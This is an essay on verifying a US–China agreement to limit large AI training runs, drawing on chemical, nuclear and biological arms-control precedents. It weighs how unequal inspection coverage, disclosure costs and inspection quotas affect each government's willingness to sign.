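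The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the convention's inspections, reported in July 2025 that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997 (OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025)). Members had instead asked for other help, such as missions to Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

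That still seems to be true, although Sudan has given members a strong reason to ask. In 2025, the United States accused the Sudanese government of using chemical weapons in 2024 and imposed sanctions. Human Rights Watch (2025) urged the convention's members to support a challenge inspection. Sudan investigated itself and reported no evidence of chemical weapons at the places it had examined. *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the American ambassador replied that this was no substitute for independent verification. The ambassador also called for "unhindered, transparent access", although the United States could have requested an inspection itself.

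Several governments have taken the milder step of asking Sudan for clarification, the organisation told The National (2026). The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article encourages members to try this first. At a conference on 23 November, the organisation's head mentioned only such requests and an offer of technical help, according to the Russian state news report *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (Sputnik, 2026). A week later, the Executive Council was still examining the allegations (Matiashe, 2026, *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons*).

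Countries had missed opportunities to request a challenge inspection before Sudan. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argued that the American-led coalition should have requested one in 2018 instead of bombing Syria. Stricker (2026), in *Countering Iran’s Covert Chemical Weapons Program*, describes how the United States has also long accused Iran of running a secret chemical weapons programme.

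Governments may avoid requesting inspections because they have to include supporting information, which could expose an intelligence source. An inspection that found nothing would also help the accused country, which might then demand one in return. The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations, but nobody can measure that. The record does show that governments won't necessarily use a legal right to inspect military sites.

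### A challenge inspection of a cluster

The chemical inspection timetable would suit checks on an AI site's hardware better than checks on its data. The 32,000 H100s in the reference run would fill about 4,000 servers, weighing around 500 tonnes in total. A government would struggle to remove them in five days while inspectors watched the gates, but it could stop the run, copy the model and wipe the logs in a few hours. Logging off computers at a chemical plant protects secrets without destroying the chemical evidence, whereas at a data centre the evidence is on the computers.

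A challenge inspection would therefore work much better if the two countries also declared their military capacity. Inspectors who found 32,000 chips at an undeclared site could then prove a breach from the chips alone, which they could not do if the site were exempt.

Inspectors would need records made before they arrived to find out what a declared military cluster had been doing. The army could install the taps and sealed computers in Cankaya's design, but keep the hashes on site and have samples checked only after a challenge. The army would still have to accept a jointly approved device in a secret building, and this method of checking training is not ready yet.

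Daley wants a rapid challenge process because discovering a run after the developer has copied the model is too late to serve as a warning. If the secretariat made its request on day 60 of a 90-day run, inspectors following the chemical weapons timetable would reach the racks by about day 65, but if it waited until day 88, they would arrive after the run had ended.

The two governments would also need a different rule for blocking inspections from the one in the chemical convention. That convention has 193 members, so an accused country can't stop an inspection alone. If Washington and Beijing ran a secretariat jointly, either could block any request that needed both to agree. Inspections would have to go ahead unless both voted to stop them, perhaps with a yearly quota to discourage using them to look for secrets. A government could still refuse to let inspectors in, but Baker and colleagues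 suggest that an agreement could treat refusal as a violation in itself.

Governments could make refusals less likely by building AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, as Harack and colleagues recommend. An army would find it easier to admit foreign inspectors to a separate data centre than to one inside a command bunker.

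## How unequal coverage affects willingness to sign

A government deciding whether to sign the reference agreement would compare what it gains from the other country's restraint with what it gives up. Restraint here means carrying out no undeclared training runs above the threshold. In a simple model, a state signs if

*p* × *V* > *C* + *D*

where *V* is the value of the other state's restraint, *p* is the state's confidence that the other will comply, *C* is the cost of its own restraint and *D* is the cost of what it discloses to inspectors. If *V* is 10, *C* is 4 and *D* is 1 (all invented values), the state has to be more than 50% confident. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, puts the same condition in words: restraint makes sense only for a country that is confident enough that its rival is also under restraint.

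A state would need more confidence to sign if its rival's cheating would leave it worse off than having no agreement. If that extra harm were 5, the state would need to be more than 67% confident.

Now suppose most of State B's chips are in owned clusters, so State A is only 30% confident that B will comply. State B can see A's customer records and is 70% confident that A will comply. (Better checks would usually raise confidence, but confidence is not the same as coverage, which is weak evidence of whether a state could hide a run.) State B could raise A's confidence to 60% by opening its clusters to inspectors, though this would place some extra burden on B.

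| What State B does | Extra disclosure cost to B | A's net gain | B's net gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its clusters closed | 0 | −2 | +2 | A refuses |
| Opens them | 1 | +1 | +1 | Both sign |
| Opens them | 2.5 | +1 | −0.5 | B refuses unless A compensates it |
| Opens them | 4 | +1 | −2 | No agreement |

If B keeps its clusters closed, it loses an agreement it wanted, even if it is perfectly honest, because A's confidence depends on what A can check. Being hard to check would help B only if A signed anyway.

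The United States and China may both be in A's position. Each could probably hide a training run from cloud records, so those records alone could leave both governments less than 50% confident, in which case neither would sign.

### Access can reassure one side and endanger the other

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain how two states can fail to reach an agreement that would benefit both. In their model, one state can arm and the other monitors it. Monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating, which they call the transparency requirement. It must also not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to exploit the information than to keep the agreement, which is the security requirement.

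More access makes a state more transparent but less secure. Two states can make a deal if the least access that reassures one is still safe for the other. Otherwise, no level of access works. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

They conclude that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could make the checks as thorough as necessary without risking their security. The obstacle to a deal is the other information that inspectors learn.

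For example, between the world wars the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in open dockyards where spies and journalists could follow the work. They made no such agreement on aircraft or armies. Checking aircraft would have meant inspecting civilian factories, and Britain resisted inspections partly because they would expose the "bareness of the cupboard", as the First Lord of the Admiralty described its depleted military stocks.

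A cluster of 32,000 chips is large and slow to build, like a battleship, but the same equipment does civilian and military work, as in an aircraft factory. A lower threshold would bring in smaller clusters, and the comparison to an aircraft factory would then fit better.

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a closed state, or for one whose armed forces run the relevant sites, because inspectors would be more likely to come across other secrets. This makes unequal coverage harder to correct, because the state that outsiders can see least without its help may also have the most to lose by helping them. If that state refused inspections, outsiders would also find it hard to tell why. Saddam Hussein, for example, kept inspectors out of palaces because he feared a coup, not to hide weapons.

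Coe and Vaynman's theory fits the cases they examine, but other explanations could also fit some of them. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic disputes over verification are difficult because access is usually dangerous.

### How doubts lead to demands for more access

Daley thinks the two explanations reinforce each other. A government that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which increases the fear of espionage.

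Suppose State A's negotiators would accept 60% confidence, which places an extra burden of 1 on State B and leaves both better off. Opponents in A's legislature then insist on 80%. B would have to open far more sites to provide that, which would raise its extra burden to 6. A would then gain 3 and B would lose 4, so A could not fully compensate B and still benefit from the deal.

Better monitoring technology may not make governments more willing to sign. Daley points out that a series of simple reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a record of outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. A cautious government would therefore judge the risk of disclosure by what its rival might eventually learn.

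Real technical doubts can also serve a political purpose. During the test-ban talks, opponents of a ban pointed out that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This was possible, but how practical it was depended on the geology, the construction work and other evidence the explosion would leave. Opponents could choose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) likewise concludes from nuclear history that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking.

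To slow the cycle, Daley suggests letting inspected states check exactly what inspectors collect, keep and pass on. He also suggests that a panel both sides trust test possible evasions in advance, so that negotiators have measured error rates to discuss. He doesn't claim that either measure would break the cycle, and nobody knows whether the first could withstand a hostile government.

### Why a leader may need more confidence than a follower

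The two countries might put different values into the model. A country that is ahead has less to fear from its rival's next training run and may give up more by announcing its own. If its *V* is 7, its *C* is 5 and its *D* is 1, it needs about 86% confidence. A country that is behind, with a *V* of 12, a *C* of 3 and a *D* of 1, needs 33%.

If the leader needs more confidence before signing, Washington would be the harder government to satisfy, because the United States is currently ahead. Daley concedes that a confident leader has little reason to join, but adds that the country behind may welcome the warning. Unequal coverage does the most damage if the checks cover less of the follower's training, because the leader then gets too little of the assurance it needs.

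A leader could still have a reason to sign. Coe and Vaynman argue that even people who want military superiority should prefer to get it at the lowest cost, which an agreement might allow.

The follower also has secrets to protect. Inspectors might learn how few chips it has or which components it cannot make, much as they would have learned how little Britain had. With American export controls in force, China's *D* could therefore be well above 1.

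### Three inspections or seven

The negotiations that failed in 1963 over underground nuclear tests show that a dispute over the number of inspections may have little to do with detection. Time's *world test ban chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, when the United States was suggesting 20. The Soviet Union withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963, the Soviet limit was again roughly three, and the United States had come down to seven.

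The American figures began with a scientific rule, which Arthur Dean, who had led the American delegation, explained in a letter that month (Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*). The United States had wanted one inspection for every five seismic events that instruments could not identify. Soviet scientists estimated that their territory had no more than 60 such events a year, which would mean 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were more, which could raise the number to 20. By November 1962, Dean had already come down to between eight and ten inspections.

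If one of 60 unidentified events were a bomb and inspectors chose at random, they would have a 5% chance of finding it with three inspections, 12% with seven, and only 20% even with Dean's original 12. Inspectors would really choose the most suspicious events, so their chances would be better, but the difference between three and seven inspections would hardly determine whether the system was reliable or useless.

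Dean had a more practical objection to a very small quota. He told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that two or three inspections would in practice mean one, because Washington could never let itself run out of inspections and would face a long argument over using the rest. A state allowed three visits a year to its rival's data centres would have the same problem.

The Kennedy administration also disagreed internally over how many inspections it needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, which supports Daley's view that the number was a political judgement. In a March 1963 letter to Kennedy, described in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested that they might settle on about five. The next month Britain and the United States offered a pool of 30 inspections over seven years, according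 to the press report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. Neither proposal led to a comprehensive ban.

If Coe and Vaynman are right about closed states, the same number of inspections would have been a bigger concession for Moscow than for Washington. Visitors to the Soviet Union could learn the kinds of things that American newspapers already reported about the United States.

### Inspectors in Votkinsk and Utah

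The United States and the Soviet Union did better with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted missile with a very similar first stage. The United States wanted inspectors at the factory gates to make sure that no SS-20s came out.

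The United States was not making a similar missile, so the Soviet Union had no equivalent need. But for reciprocity, the United States opened a plant in Magna, Utah, to Soviet inspectors. The plant had made rocket motors for banned American missiles. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, each country could station up to 30 inspectors outside the other's plant, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could patrol the perimeter but not go inside. At Votkinsk, the Americans could weigh, measure and scan railcars, and look inside a missile's canister eight times a year.

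Under the treaty, both countries would also lose their right to keep inspectors at the gates if, after the first two years, the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling the similar missile. The Soviet inspectors would then have to leave Utah even if nothing there had changed.

This was a narrower system than Washington had first proposed. According to Coe and Vaynman, American negotiators asked for "anytime anywhere" inspections in the early 1980s, then concluded that their own country could not accept them. The later plan could miss some violations, but it protected far more secrets. Soviet leaders also changed their minds after deciding that their generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence. The cycle Daley describes can therefore run in reverse if both governments accept less access.

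An AI agreement could copy the exchange of sites. China might open one of its largest owned clusters, and the United States might open one of Google's in return, even if Beijing worried more about rented clusters. Each government could tell its critics that the other had accepted the same burden. Even with an exchange, equal treatment took some work in 1988, and *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* lists it among the significant issues in the inspectors' first weeks.

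The method of inspection would transfer less well to AI. A missile has to leave the factory through a gate large enough for a railcar, but a finished model can leave a data centre over a cable or on a hard disk. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the data centre's network connections or its chips as well as its doors.

### The rejected protocol on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. In the 1990s its members began negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations from certain biological facilities and allowed visits to them. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the protocol would not improve confidence in compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. In the model's terms, the United States thought *p* would barely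 rise and *D* would be high.

The duties were similar on paper, but the United States had more to reveal than most members because its biotechnology industry and biodefence programme were very large. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that American drug companies had lobbied against a protocol in the 1990s because they feared for their trade secrets. American AI developers could make much the same complaint about an agreement that relied mainly on cloud records.

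Disclosure was probably one of several reasons. Daley also mentions disputes over biodefence and export controls, and the Bush administration was sceptical of multilateral treaties. Biology is also harder to check than AI training, because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, while a large AI cluster at least needs a lot of power and many chips. Still, the talks suggest that an influential industry can make equal duties unacceptable if it expects to bear most of the burden.

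### Why so many states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty

About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, although its duties are openly unequal. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France may keep nuclear weapons. Every other member has to do without them and accept IAEA inspections of all its nuclear material.

In the model, the bargain still makes sense for most members. They had no plans to build a bomb, so *C* was low, and they gained a good deal if their neighbours didn't get one. The treaty also promised help with civilian nuclear power and committed the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. Members with large nuclear industries, such as West Germany and Japan, worried that inspections would put their companies at a disadvantage. In 1967 President Johnson responded by offering to open American civilian plants to IAEA inspection, a gesture similar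 to the one at Magna.

India refused to join the treaty and called it discriminatory. The United States and China would be more likely to react like India than like a small state with no weapons programme, because neither would accept a junior position in AI.

The treaty isn't really a precedent for unequal duties between rivals either. The United States and the Soviet Union first had to settle their dispute over sharing nuclear weapons within NATO, one of the cases in CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), and the treaty then gave them the same privileges and put the extra burden on everyone else. It may therefore be a better guide to what Washington and Beijing could ask of countries such as Malaysia and Japan, where Chinese developers rent chips. Those countries might agree to report the rentals without getting access to American or Chinese clusters in return, if they gained enough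 from the agreement.

### What Chinese and Western researchers propose together

In a joint paper published in late November 2026, twelve Chinese and Western scholars are cautious about what is ready. Shih and colleagues first turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims, then discuss verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, which they treat as complementary. Customer records would fit most naturally under oversight, and checks on chips and buildings under infrastructure.

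Scholars from both countries regard some of these methods as more mature than others. They expect that more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and companies will be needed before the two countries can find arrangements acceptable to both. They also want research on verification that both sides can trust. This shows that experts from both countries can describe the problem in the same terms, though it falls well short of a draft agreement and scholars can't commit their governments.

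The Chinese scholar Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. For declared clusters, such proofs would raise *p* while keeping *D* low.

### Matched inspection quotas

Equal quotas are easy to explain to the public, but they can mean equal numbers of visits or equal chances of visiting any given site. Suppose the United States declares 80 large clusters, China declares 40, and each country accepts ten random visits a year. A Chinese site then has a 25% chance of a visit and an American site has a 12.5% chance. To make the chances equal, the United States would have to accept 20 visits. Beijing could object to equal numbers of visits, and Washington could object to equal chances.

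Dean's rule of one inspection for every five events tried to give the two sides equal chances, but they could not agree on the number of events. Negotiators would have the same trouble if they tied visits to the number of chips, because estimates of each country's total are uncertain. Matching individual sites, as the INF Treaty did, would probably be simpler.

The agreement should also let inspectors save unused visits for later years, like the 30 that Britain and the United States reportedly offered. A government would then be less afraid to use one. MIRI's draft (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) instead seeks equality through separate American and Chinese verification efforts and an equal right to request challenge inspections. Neither country would have to rely on the other's findings.

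### Phased duties

The two governments could start with modest duties and add harder ones later. But if cloud records came first and checks on owned clusters followed, State A would at first reveal more than it learned. In the earlier example, A loses 2 in each year that B's clusters stay closed and gains 1 in each year that they are open. If the first phase lasted one year and the second lasted four, A would sign only if it thought the second phase was more than 50% likely to happen.

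State A would have good reason to doubt that State B would open its clusters on time. Once B had A's records, it would have most of what it wanted and could delay. The agreement could reduce this risk by ending A's duty to share records if B missed the deadline, much as the inspection rights at Votkinsk and Magna depended on each other. An even better option would be to start both duties on the same day, with fewer records and only a few site visits at first.

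### Compensation

In the table's third row, B loses 0.5 by opening its clusters while A gains 1. State A could therefore offer B something worth between 0.5 and 1, and both would be better off.

The United States did something like this after the Cold War, when it paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union through the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) reports that many supporters of binding arms control turned to such projects and to voluntary transparency in the 1990s because they expected faster results. Russia badly needed the money then, but China doesn't need American money now and would be more likely to ask for chips.

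Many in Washington would resist. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that critics expect Beijing to use AI talks as cover for complaints about export controls. IAPS's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* acknowledges a similar worry, that China will demand concessions just for taking part, and recommends rough symmetry as the best protection. Selling China more chips could also defeat the purpose, because the buyers might put them in clusters they own.

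Allowing more offshore rentals would be a better form of compensation. Chinese developers would get the computing power they want, foreign providers would keep records of it, and if Beijing broke the agreement, Washington could withdraw the licences that its November rule requires.

Compensation can make up for a known cost, such as the expense of hosting inspectors, but it has a limit that the simple model omits. If A could use what it learned to gain a decisive advantage, B would have to trust A to keep paying rather than use that advantage. Coe and Vaynman find that when the danger is that severe, no division of the benefits produces a stable deal.

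### Starting with voluntary exchanges

The governments could also test methods together before either accepts an obligation. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test site. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) cite the experiment as a precedent and consider verification research well suited to cooperation between rivals.

In an AI version, each country could set aside a small cluster with nothing valuable on it. Engineers from both sides would train a model there, attach power sensors and network taps, and see how accurately they could estimate the size of the training run. They could then try to hide a second run from their own equipment. Each country would host one test, so the exchange would be equal despite the unequal coverage. The results would also make it harder for critics to make up error rates.

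The two countries have some places to begin. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a meeting in March 2026 at which researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum and Chinese scholars compared their countries' rules for frontier AI. IFP wants Washington to use the official dialogue to prepare verification measures. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe a planned channel for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security. These reports would reveal much less than customer records would, but they would not help find a secret training run.

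Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now, and suggests "AI safety in parallel", in which the two countries take separate steps to reduce risks. Because neither country's steps depend on proof of the other's, this approach avoids the signing problem but can't provide the confidence that mutual restraint would require.

Voluntary restraint can also end suddenly. The Soviet Union and the United States both rushed to carry out more nuclear tests before a pause in 1958. They stopped testing while they negotiated a ban. According to CNA's account, the pause lasted nearly three years, despite doubts about verification and domestic pressure to resume, until the Soviet Union began testing again in September 1961. AI developers could similarly rush through their largest training runs before a pause. A joint experiment carries less risk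 because neither side has to stop training during it.

It could take a long time to produce results, however. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body that spent two decades developing methods later used to verify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI changes too quickly for such a long process, so he proposes short rounds of testing that the countries could begin separately or through unofficial experts.
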